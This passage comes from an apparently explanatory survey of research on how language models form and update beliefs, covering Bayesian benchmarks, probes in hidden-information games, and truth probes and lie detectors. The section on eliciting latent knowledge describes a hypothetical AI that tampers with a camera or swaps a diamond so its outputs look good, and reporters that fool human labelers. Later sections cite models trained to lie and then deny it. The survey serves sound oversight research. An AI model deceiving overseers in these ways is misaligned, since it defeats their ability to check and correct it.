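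| List of answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| After training, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the list was 28 percentage points less accurate than asking the plain question once. This is more likely because producing a random list is a difficult and unusual task than because the settled probabilities were the model's real belief. If they were, the model's answers to the plain question would have to be more accurate than its belief. Seeds raise accuracy back to the level of the plain question, perhaps because they are themselves answers to that question and the model repeats them in similar proportions.

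Less drift didn't reliably come with better calibration either. On CommonsenseQA, the untrained model's calibration error rose with more seeds, but on a set of exam questions, five seeds reduced the error to 0.128, from 0.246 with the plain question. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration.

A stable average isn't enough to establish even the martingale property, as Kim and colleagues also note. Suppose a model tends not to repeat its last answer. It starts by giving A and B equal probabilities, then gives A a probability of 0.2 after answering A and 0.8 after answering B. Averaged over many lists, the probability of A is 0.5 at every step. But whenever the current probability is 0.2, the expected next one is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, a large and predictable change. Their main comparisons use a stricter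 measure that starts from particular lists of earlier answers and would detect this change.

A process can also have the martingale property exactly and still settle on a meaningless value. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. The expected share of red never changes, and in each run the share settles down. But it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the first few draws. A model that copies the proportions of its earlier answers would behave similarly.

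A model's own answers give it no new evidence about the world, because it generated them from what it already had. If a question has one right answer, the model's belief about which option is right therefore shouldn't change, whatever list of answers it generates. Even if the changes average to zero, they can still be mistakes. A coin is different, because the model can treat imagined tosses as if they were real and work out what would follow from them.

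Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, also tested whether models keep their beliefs when the context is extended. They used questions in which any option is correct, to separate consistency from the ability to solve the problem. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but larger size alone did not.

### Comparisons with exact posteriors

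Coherence tests can't show whether each change in belief is the right size. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model saw 100 tosses of a biased coin, one per turn of a conversation. Its output probability for heads was compared with (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in the n tosses so far. The models usually moved in the right direction. Smaller ones often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1, though no reasonable prior justifies near certainty about the next toss of a coin that lands heads three times in four.

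In a second task, the models read 50 film ratings by an unknown user, chose among four types of user, and predicted how the user would rate another film. The table gives the distance between the models' answers and the exact Bayesian answer, measured as the percentage of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal.

| Model | Distance for type of user | Distance for next rating |
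|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user but worse at giving the right distribution over ratings. Some of the error was unavoidable because the prompts described each type only by its average rating for each film, while the exact calculation used the full distributions. But no model was given the full distributions, so this doesn't readily explain why the larger ones did worse on ratings.

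*BayesBench* also compared presenting the coin tosses one per turn with presenting them all in a single prompt. Smaller models sometimes gave visibly different probabilities in the two cases, although the evidence was the same. A filter's posterior depends only on the observations, so at least one of the two answers had to be wrong.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a more favorable result for larger models. It calculates how far a model's output probabilities should move according to the model's own likelihoods, and finds that the actual changes correlate more strongly with these predictions in larger and more capable models. But a model that always moved twice as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation of 1, so this result is compatible with the overshooting in *BayesBench*.

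There is also evidence of overshooting outside coin tosses. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied why background information in the prompt did so little to help models that reason before answering optimize experiments. The models might have relied too heavily on that information and ignored the data, or they might have overreacted to the data. To distinguish these explanations, the study measured whether changes in the models' beliefs could be predicted from their earlier beliefs.

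Suppose a filter tracking the sealed machine ignores its prior and treats "sound" and "faulty" as equally likely before each observation. It then gives "sound" a probability of 0.125 after an alarm and 0.75 after silence. If the correct prior is 0.74, these probabilities average 0.59, so the belief falls by 0.15 on average. If the correct prior is 0.26, they average 0.41, so it rises by 0.15. High beliefs predictably fall and low ones rise, so a plot of the change against the prior has a negative slope. A filter that overweights its prior, making the belief more extreme, gives a positive slope.

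The biochemical study found overreaction, and most of the prior seemed to be lost at the first update. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same slope to test for the opposite fault, entrenchment, in extended reasoning.

### Reasoning and code

Many of these failures come from models that had to answer immediately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models that could reason and use tools.

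The researchers first tested coherence using bets. Someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets, one on each outcome, even though at most one ticket will pay out a dollar. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. When the researchers asked for related forecasts in separate conversations, they could construct Dutch books in more than half of 30 scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked in one conversation, the figure fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4 31B. Apparently, a model that sees its earlier numbers can make the later ones fit. This is some evidence that the model does not consult a fixed set of probabilities each time.

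To test updating, the researchers built ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated the prior and all the rules linking classes to results, so they could calculate the exact posterior. The model chose up to six experiments and reported its posterior after each one. In a second test, based on the game Twenty Questions, they compared a model's beliefs about a hidden animal with the beliefs implied by its own likelihoods.

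Without reasoning, all five open models soon moved far from the exact answers in both tests. By the end, they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian player did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came very close to the exact posterior in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player throughout. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions.

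A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called for a simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player.

Some language models can now update by Bayes' rule. But in ProteinWorld the prompt supplied every number, and the models worked out the answer in writing or in code. A student can do the same in an exam about a disease she has no opinion on. The result shows that a model with tools can compute and report a posterior, but not that its activations held that posterior before the calculation, or that they would update correctly when nobody has asked for a probability.

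*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models' stated beliefs in persuasion games were close to Bayesian by default. Prompting the models to use Bayes' rule did not eliminate the remaining deviations.

### When inexact updates do better

Researchers can test how a model updates its beliefs even if nobody knows the right likelihoods, by using the model's own. Chen, Jörke and colleagues at Apple (2026) did this in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. As Filbry and colleagues describe the design, the Apple team obtained a model's prior and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, multiplied them, and measured how far the model's posterior was from the result. The team calls this distance the information processing gap. Some ways of presenting evidence to the model produced nearly exact updates, while with others the model seemed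 to rely on a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the tasks.

This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because Bayes' rule gives the best answer only if the prior and the likelihoods are right. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) likewise points out that the measure of information loss from which such gaps derive reflects agreement with the prior and the likelihood, not closeness to the truth.

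With the stuck relay, for example, the right belief in "sound" after the second ring is still 0.33, but the exact update under the filter's wrong model gives 0.07. A cruder filter that gives repeated alarms half their usual weight (by taking the square root of the likelihood ratio) breaks Bayes' rule but gets closer to the right belief, at 0.16. A language model that discounts repeated reports could likewise end up with more accurate beliefs.

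Chen, Jörke and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. Another explanation is that the models have information that their stated likelihoods don't reflect. An experienced doctor may recognize pneumonia reliably and still give poor estimates of how often it causes each symptom. If the same is true of a model, its direct answer draws on better information than its likelihoods do, and users should ask for the posterior directly. If the model's picture of the world is wrong, it needs better training.

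It is hard to tell from outputs alone which explanation is right. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model's stated medical probabilities are coherent and compares them with its decisions. It points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that don't fit together. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that a model has misreported its beliefs.

### Updating in the activations

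Chlon and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. A probe recovered the number of heads and the number of tosses almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9998. The probe for the proportion of heads, which is closer to a belief about the coin, reached only 0.90. They then copied a small part of the activations from one prompt to another with different counts. At one layer, this restored 88 percent of the difference in the model's predictions, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. So the model uses something closely tied to the counts. But counts only summarize the evidence, and the example of the machine that counted coin tosses showed that the same counts can support several different posteriors.

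A researcher could apply the martingale test directly to a decoded belief without knowing the true state. The researcher would stop a text at some point, decode the belief about a fixed claim, and decode it again after each token that might come next. The average of the new beliefs, weighted by the model's output probabilities for those tokens, should equal the old belief. A probe that always outputs the base rate would pass, so the test would be informative only for a probe that also tracks the truth. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared decoded updates with Bayesian ones in games. It found that decoded updates were closer to Bayes' rule than stated updates in early rounds, but later deteriorated.

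## Beliefs about opponents in games with hidden information

A card player has to estimate what the other players hold and then act on the estimate, so a single experiment with games can measure what a model believes, how it updates that belief and how it acts on it. The researchers also know the true hidden state, because they deal the cards. Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu ran the fullest experiment of this kind in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They decoded beliefs about opponents from the activations of three models with public weights (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) and compared these beliefs with what the models said and did.

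### Three games and a control

The simplest of the three is a matrix game. In each round, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table of payoffs in the prompt determines how many points each gets. The language model plays against an opponent whose probability of choosing A never changes. In some versions, the hidden state is that probability. In others, the prompt describes two types of opponent, and the hidden state is which type the model faces.

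The second game is a version of Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker. Three players each get one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins. In the third game, The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word from a list of 16. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who doesn't know the word.

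Sobotka and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model acts, and also asked the models to state their beliefs. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had no trained probe and instead compared the activations with the vectors for the candidate words.

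To check whether the probes might be computing the answer themselves instead of reading it from the model, the researchers fitted a linear predictor to the raw game information from Llama's matrix games. This control predicted the opponent's probability of choosing A nearly as well as the probe did, because that probability is close to the share of A's so far. It predicted the opponent's type only at chance, while the probe did much better. No fixed weighting of the moves can identify the type, because an A is evidence for the first type only if that type plays A more often than the second, which varies from game to game.

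This is good evidence that Llama's activations combine the moves with the descriptions of the types. A network with random weights would have been a useful second control.

However, the inference was fragile. When each type's habits also depended on the color of the round, the probes' accuracy fell below 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5). A nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the restriction to linear probes doesn't fully explain the drop.

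### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

To test updating, it helps to express a belief as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one type divided by the probability of the other. Bayes' rule then becomes addition. After each move by the opponent, the log-odds should change by

ln [ P(move | first type) / P(move | second type) ]

Suppose the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. Seeing A doubles the odds of the first type, so it should add ln 2 to the log-odds. Starting from even odds, the probability of the first type rises to 2/3 after one A and 0.8 after two. Seeing B should subtract ln 3, because the second type plays B three times as often. A given move should change the log-odds by the same amount whatever the current belief is.

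The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation, over many games, between the observed changes in log-odds and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* introduced it for output probabilities. One example measures how far the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" shifts a model's favorite author from Shakespeare toward Jane Austen.

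A correlation ignores scale, so the slope of the line relating observed to required changes also matters. The slope is 1 if updates are the right size on average. In that earlier work, it was below 1 for every model, and between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten models whose slopes the paper lists. Those ten therefore updated less than half as much, on average, as their own likelihoods implied, even though their correlations were as high as 0.74.

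Sobotka and colleagues extended the coefficient to decoded beliefs. In the matrix games, the prompt gives each type's probabilities, so the required change in belief can be calculated exactly. In poker, the researchers prompted the opponent's model with each possible card in turn and measured the probability it assigned to the bet it had actually made. They used a similar method for clues in The Chameleon. These likelihoods should be accurate for an opponent that the model controls, but nobody told the player how its opponents play. A low coefficient in these two games could therefore mean either that the player updated badly or that it had the wrong idea of how its opponents play.

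At first, decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than stated ones. In Llama's early rounds of the matrix games, the slope was also close to 1. But the coefficient for decoded beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in the other two. The slope fell too, so the same evidence changed the beliefs less, on average, later in the game.

### Whether the probe could cause the decline

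The paper doesn't specify whether it used one probe for all rounds or a separate probe for each. It lists a single set of training settings for each model and hidden state, and one supplementary analysis pools all 15 rounds, which suggests a shared probe. This matters because a decline in the coefficient could come from the probe as well as from the model.

Random probe error would lower the correlation but not, on average, the slope, so it can't explain both changes. Probabilities saturating near 0 or 1 could explain both. After eight A's and two B's in the example above, the odds are 2⁸/3² to 1, and the probability of the first type is 0.966. Another A should raise it to 0.983. If the probe outputs 0.970 instead, it is wrong by just over one percentage point, but its log-odds have risen by only 0.13 instead of 0.69. Fitting a probe for accurate probabilities penalizes such small errors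 only slightly.

A shared probe could also fail if the model stores the share of A's instead of the counts. An A that follows one A and one B raises the share from 0.50 to 0.67. An A that follows eight A's and two B's raises it from 0.80 to only 0.82. A probe with fixed weights would show the second change as about one-ninth as large, even though the evidence is equally strong. Separate probes could correct for this by giving the share more weight in later rounds, but then some of the apparent change in belief would come from switching probes.

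The stated beliefs also declined, even though they involve no trained probe, which suggests that the probes don't fully explain the decline. This happened even in GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose activations are not public. The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering. Stated probabilities can also saturate, so the decline could still be partly an artifact.

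There is also independent evidence that language models give later examples less weight. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the total evidence from N examples in a prompt as growing with N raised to a power below 1. If that power were one half, the tenth example would add only 16 percent as much evidence as the first.

The models probably underreact later in a game, but the size of the effect in their activations is uncertain. In a filter, shrinking updates can be a symptom of divergence, but a falling coefficient doesn't show whether the belief is getting worse. Comparing surprise with entropy in every round would show whether the beliefs were becoming miscalibrated.

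### Large updates in poker

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain ran a contrasting test with two-player poker. They asked Llama 3.1 70B for 1,084 beliefs about its opponent's hand and compared them with two calculated posteriors. One was based only on the cards visible to the model, and the other was also based on the opponent's actions.

Llama's beliefs were slightly closer to the posterior that ignored the actions than to the one that accounted for them. It also neglected base rates, giving the weakest category of hands a probability of 17 percent when the correct figure was 66 percent. Its updates were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones.

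This fault may be more like the one in the matrix games than it seems, because a slope below 1 can occur even when the updates are large. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the typical observed update to the typical required one. If Ilanyan and Jain's figures describe that ratio, the slope in their experiment would be between about 0.2 and 0.4. Llama's beliefs moved a lot, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. In the matrix games, too, a falling slope could accompany large, erratic changes, which would go unnoticed unless researchers also report the spread of the updates.

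The two tests also differ in what they measured and in what the model had to know. Ilanyan and Jain measured stated beliefs in poker, where learning from a bet requires knowing how the opponent bets with each hand. In the matrix games, the prompt supplied the equivalent numbers.

Poker players call the distribution over an opponent's possible hands a *range*. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) finds that recent reasoning models play better than earlier ones but still don't seem to consider ranges when choosing an action. A network trained on poker records alone might learn to consider them. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) argues that predicting the next action in such records requires a belief about the hidden hands. It predicts that the network updates this belief by adding log-likelihood ratios, as in the example with A and B.

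### Separating the estimator from the controller

Engineers usually divide a system that acts under uncertainty into two parts. The *estimator* turns observations into a posterior, and the *controller* turns the posterior into an action. In principle, this division loses nothing, because a correct posterior contains all the information from past observations that is relevant to future payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues take their definition of belief partly from this tradition, citing Karl Åström (1965) and Edward Sondik (1978).

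The controller needs only the posterior mean if the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. But the controller for the robot at the door also needs the small probability that the door is closed.

Separating the estimator from the controller makes faults easier to find. Engineers can compare the estimator's output with the true state while the controller is off, and they can give the controller the true state to see whether it acts well. A language model has no such boundary, since the same layers both estimate the state and choose actions. Researchers can imitate the separation by connecting a probe to a simple controller of their own.

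Suppose that choosing A pays 5 points if the opponent also chooses A and 1 point if the opponent chooses B, while choosing B pays 2 and 4. If the decoded probability that the opponent will choose A is 0.7, the expected payoffs are:

Choose A: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8

Choose B: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6

The *best response* to this belief is A. It would also be A at 0.55 or 0.95, because the two actions are equally good at 0.5 and A is better above that. Payoffs can therefore show whether a belief is on the right side of a threshold, but not whether it is calibrated.

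### Playing worse than the decoded belief allows

Sobotka and colleagues calculated how each model would have scored in 1,000 matrix games if it had always chosen the best response to its decoded belief. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama's actual choices scored 34. Best responses to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2 percent of the gap between that score and perfect play, raising the score to about 97.

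For all three models, these best responses would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. This is weaker evidence of bad play than it seems, because the researchers compared a fixed choice with the model's probabilities for A and B. Even if the model chose the better action 99 percent of the time, always choosing it would earn slightly more. With only two actions, the figure therefore mainly measures how often the decoded belief identified the better one. Llama's score of 34 is stronger evidence of bad play.

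Bad play can also have causes other than failing to use a belief. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does, and a player can choose well without any belief about the opponent. If the player always chooses correctly in those games, a success rate of 95 percent overall implies about 90 percent in the games where the belief matters. Separate scores for the two halves would show how much of the lost payoff came from ignoring the opponent.

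Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When the best response to the decoded belief was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, Llama gave it a lower probability that varied widely. The preference stayed with the letter A when the researchers reordered the actions. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' play considerably, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

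The researchers also steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, then compared the resulting play with the models' play when the prompt itself supported the target belief. In the matrix games, steering moved play toward the target in about 70 percent of trials, where chance would give 50 percent. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the figure was about 50 percent.

A weak effect from steering can have several causes. The model may hardly use its estimate, or the probe's weights may point in a direction the model hardly uses, as Emneby and colleagues found in the three-state network. Steering in a straight line may also have distorted the activations, as it did with the lists of numbers.

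More capable models seem to use their beliefs better. Acting on its stated beliefs would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5 percent of matrix games with two actions, but in 28.1 percent of those with three.

Smolin and Wilder also offered models equivalent decisions in different forms and found a smaller gap in stronger models. For example, a model should act at the same degree of belief whether the prompt sets a threshold of one third, penalizes missed cases twice as heavily as false alarms, or offers a bet at two to one. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined most closely, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three forms. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before betting.

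### Measuring the gap between belief and action

A player can lose points by choosing badly or by not knowing the hidden state. Okcu and colleagues separate these losses with a formula:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

In the example with payoffs, choosing B earns an expected 2.6, and the best action under the same belief earns 3.8, so the *belief-action gap* is 1.2. A player who knew the opponent's move in advance would earn 5 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, or 4.7 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth another 0.9, which brings the expected regret of choosing B to 2.1.

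They applied this to gpt-oss 20B in a text maze where the agent needs a key to open a door. The maze has no stated payoffs, so they inferred each position's value to the model from its choices. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and fell to 0.268 after written reasoning, even though the decoded belief became less precise. On positions the researchers hadn't used to fit the probes, the probe identified the agent's exact location 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after.

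The smaller gap may be partly a product of the vaguer belief. When a belief spreads over many positions, the expected values of different moves tend to be closer together, so a wrong move appears to lose less value. Expected regret, which also includes the value lost by not knowing the position, fell much less, from 0.681 to 0.582. The inferred values are also unreliable. They predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions.

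The model's reported beliefs rarely changed when its plan did. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model repeatedly during its reasoning and recorded which move it preferred and how it described the maze. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its description changed in only 14 of those cases. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice usually made it switch, even when it had been fairly sure of its first. The written reasoning clearly influenced the model's action, but mostly without correcting its description of the maze.

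### Whether a barely used estimate is a belief

People sometimes act against what they believe. Someone may know that a slot machine loses money on average and keep playing. We still say she believes that it loses money, because the belief affects other things she does, such as advising a friend not to play. But Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion wouldn't count an estimate as a model's belief if the estimate influenced nothing.

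The estimates in the matrix games seem to lie between these cases. Steering had some effect on play, and the models could often report something about their opponents when asked. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, shortly before the next action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. We would expect this order if the model inferred the type first and then used it, but this evidence is only correlational.

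The evidence that Llama inferred a hidden state and the evidence that it failed to use one also concern different states. The probe for the opponent's type clearly beat the control that used raw game information, so the type is the better candidate for something the model worked out. But the payoff calculations used the opponent's probability of choosing A, which the control estimated nearly as well as the probe did. A program that counted the opponent's moves could therefore have outperformed Llama without access to its activations. The calculations show that Llama made poor use of information in its prompt, but they are weaker evidence that it ignored a belief of its own.

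Good play doesn't require a decodable belief about the opponent's type either. The probes were least accurate in the hardest version of the type games, where the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type. Yet Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94 percent of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have chosen its action directly from the payoffs and past moves.

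A better test would use games in which the two types call for opposite actions. Researchers would change the decoded type in an earlier layer and check whether the model switched to the other action. They would also check whether an equally large change in an unrelated direction left the action unchanged.

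## Truth probes and the search for latent knowledge

Researchers could check what they decoded about card players because they knew the cards. A truth probe would be most useful on questions whose answers nobody knows, but researchers have no way to check its results on those questions.

### A sensor with no second instrument

The standard statement of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many plans, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

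To predict that video correctly, the AI has to work out that the tampering will happen, so the information is somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, a component that reads this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A truth probe is a very simple reporter.

People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, describes both. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the predictor's observations and infers what a person would conclude from them. If a plan replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

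If the training answers are all correct, the two reporters fit them equally well. But suppose people label 1,000 videos and tricks lead them to mislabel 10. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990, so training favors the wrong reporter.

In estimation terms, the human labels are a sensor with a systematic error, like the one that always read 5 meters too high. More labels from the same people won't reveal the error. Researchers can't compute NEES, because no second instrument records the true state. NIS doesn't help, because it would test the predicted video, which is accurate no matter which reporter researchers attach.

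One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains how a reporter could defeat this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would give "safe" a probability of 0.9, the reporter uses those numbers to answer "safe" in a random 90 percent of such cases. Its answers then depend on the predictor's activations but contain no information beyond what is in the video.

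*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under evaluators of varying reliability, includes each evaluator's reliability in the input, and then asks for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. Researchers can't supply an ideal evaluator during training, so the method still depends on the model generalizing beyond the cases they can check.

### Learning truth from labels

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth classifier in 2023, which Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained small neural networks on a language model's activations for statements on five of the subjects, then tested them on the sixth to see whether the networks had learned something that didn't depend on the subject.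 The results were fairly impressive.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They also added a simple test, turning statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" into negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers.

| Subject | Plain statements | Negations | Negations, after training on other negations |
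|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data included the plain version of every test statement and negations from the other subject, but the probes still did little better than guessing.

A probe that simply ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the plain statement, so its accuracy on negated scientific facts would be only 17 to 19 percent. These probes did better than that. They had apparently learned a mixture of features that matched the truth on plain statements but diverged from it on negations. Levinstein and Herrmann list other features that could do the same, such as "true and easy to verify online" and "true or believed by most Westerners". Labels can't rule out a feature that agrees with the truth on every statement in the training data.

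The negation failure may be partly due to the use of an older model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models. In those models, simple probes trained on plain statements also work on logical transformations of those statements and on question answering.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, with all five prompt templates tested. On one of the harder tasks, even a probe fitted to that task reached an AUROC of only about 0.8, compared with nearly 1 on an easier task. The model may not have worked out the harder answers, in which case there was less knowledge to find. Even so, a reporter for the vault would need to transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

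*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes fitted to any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. However, a probe fitted to "expectation-inverted" lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five types. Reversing its predictions would raise this to about 0.72, so its scores were related to truth, but in the wrong direction. A probe fitted to all the data sets together did well on all of them, which is useful when researchers have labels for every kind of case they care about.

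### Learning truth from coherence

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to avoid labels in 2022. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Write p(x⁺) for the probe's output on the plain statement and p(x⁻) for its output on the negation. Fitting the probe means minimizing the average over all pairs of

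(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the *consistency loss*, which is zero if the two outputs add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the *confidence loss*, penalizes the probe unless at least one output is close to zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

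Outputs of 0.01 and 0.99 also give a loss of 0.0001. The loss is the same whichever statement gets the high score, so researchers must decide afterward which end of the scale means "true". According to Levinstein and Herrmann, the probes trained by Burns and colleagues were often more than 80 percent accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62.1 percent on GPT-J, the only model Burns's team tested that has the same basic design as today's chatbots.

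The CCS loss tests one rule of coherence at one moment. It doesn't use the true answer or compare the probe's output before and after a new observation. Even the filter with the stuck alarm relay would pass it at every step.

The confidence loss also works against calibration, because a probe can lower its loss by outputting 0.99 even when the evidence justifies 0.6. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best reveal yes-or-no beliefs. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, likewise warn that the probe scores aren't probabilities in the classical sense.

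Many features other than truth satisfy the CCS loss. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals one. So "true and commonly believed" is just as coherent as "true". Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved a more general result in 2023. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it as showing that for any CCS probe, there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss.

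For example, a probe could assign 1 to the plain statement and 0 to its negation when the pair is about an animal, and do the opposite for every other pair. Its loss would be zero, although it would have learned nothing about which statements are true.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar problem in practice. At the last layer of LLaMA 30B, their CCS probe had a loss of only 0.009 but an accuracy of 55 percent. It gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negations 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardizing the activations of each group separately, but that didn't work here. Farquhar and colleagues also found that such methods fail when truth isn't the most prominent difference between the statements.

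As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in tests of 16 models. In the models that represented the statements most consistently, the scores got worse, which suggests that the probes there depended on the meaning of "not" and didn't just detect an extra word. But the statements were mostly harmful stereotypes and their safe counterparts, so the result is better evidence about how models represent harm than about how they represent truth.

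### When the model gives a false answer

Detecting latent knowledge requires cases in which a model's output differs from what it knows. Alex Mallen and colleagues created such cases by fine-tuning "quirky" models to give wrong answers in certain contexts. *MechELK* (2026) describes these models as keeping their knowledge of the right answers. Probes at middle layers usually recovered what the model knew, even when researchers fitted them only in the truthful contexts, where the model gives the right answer.

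*The Truth Was Never Gone* found the same pattern in its game with an ally and a rival. The probe that read the secret bit backwards did so only at later layers, and at middle layers it read the bit correctly. Using a middle layer may therefore help, but researchers learned which layers worked by comparing the probes' readings with answers they already had.

Lie detectors have a related weakness. Researchers usually fit them to pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to deceive, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* controls for this by inserting responses that state no value for the secret bit and so cannot be lies. The probes could still tell the two instructions apart. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other features that earlier probes picked up, including negation,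 the probability of the text, its style, and scenarios that merely involve deception.

*Did you lie?* (2026) tries to separate lying from what a model says about it. The researchers told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked each model whether it had just lied and fitted a probe at its one-word answer. An honest model and a model that lied and denies it both answer "no", so a probe can't succeed by reading the answer alone. It could still succeed by detecting the instructions. The training questions were also all about which country a famous city is in.

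*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on characters that assert falsehoods and reported failures in role-play. The probes differed mainly in their training data, and some were effectively lie detectors, although their developers had presented them as deception probes. One data set contained 129,776 responses, but adding more examples of the same kind can't separate the label from a feature that always accompanies it.

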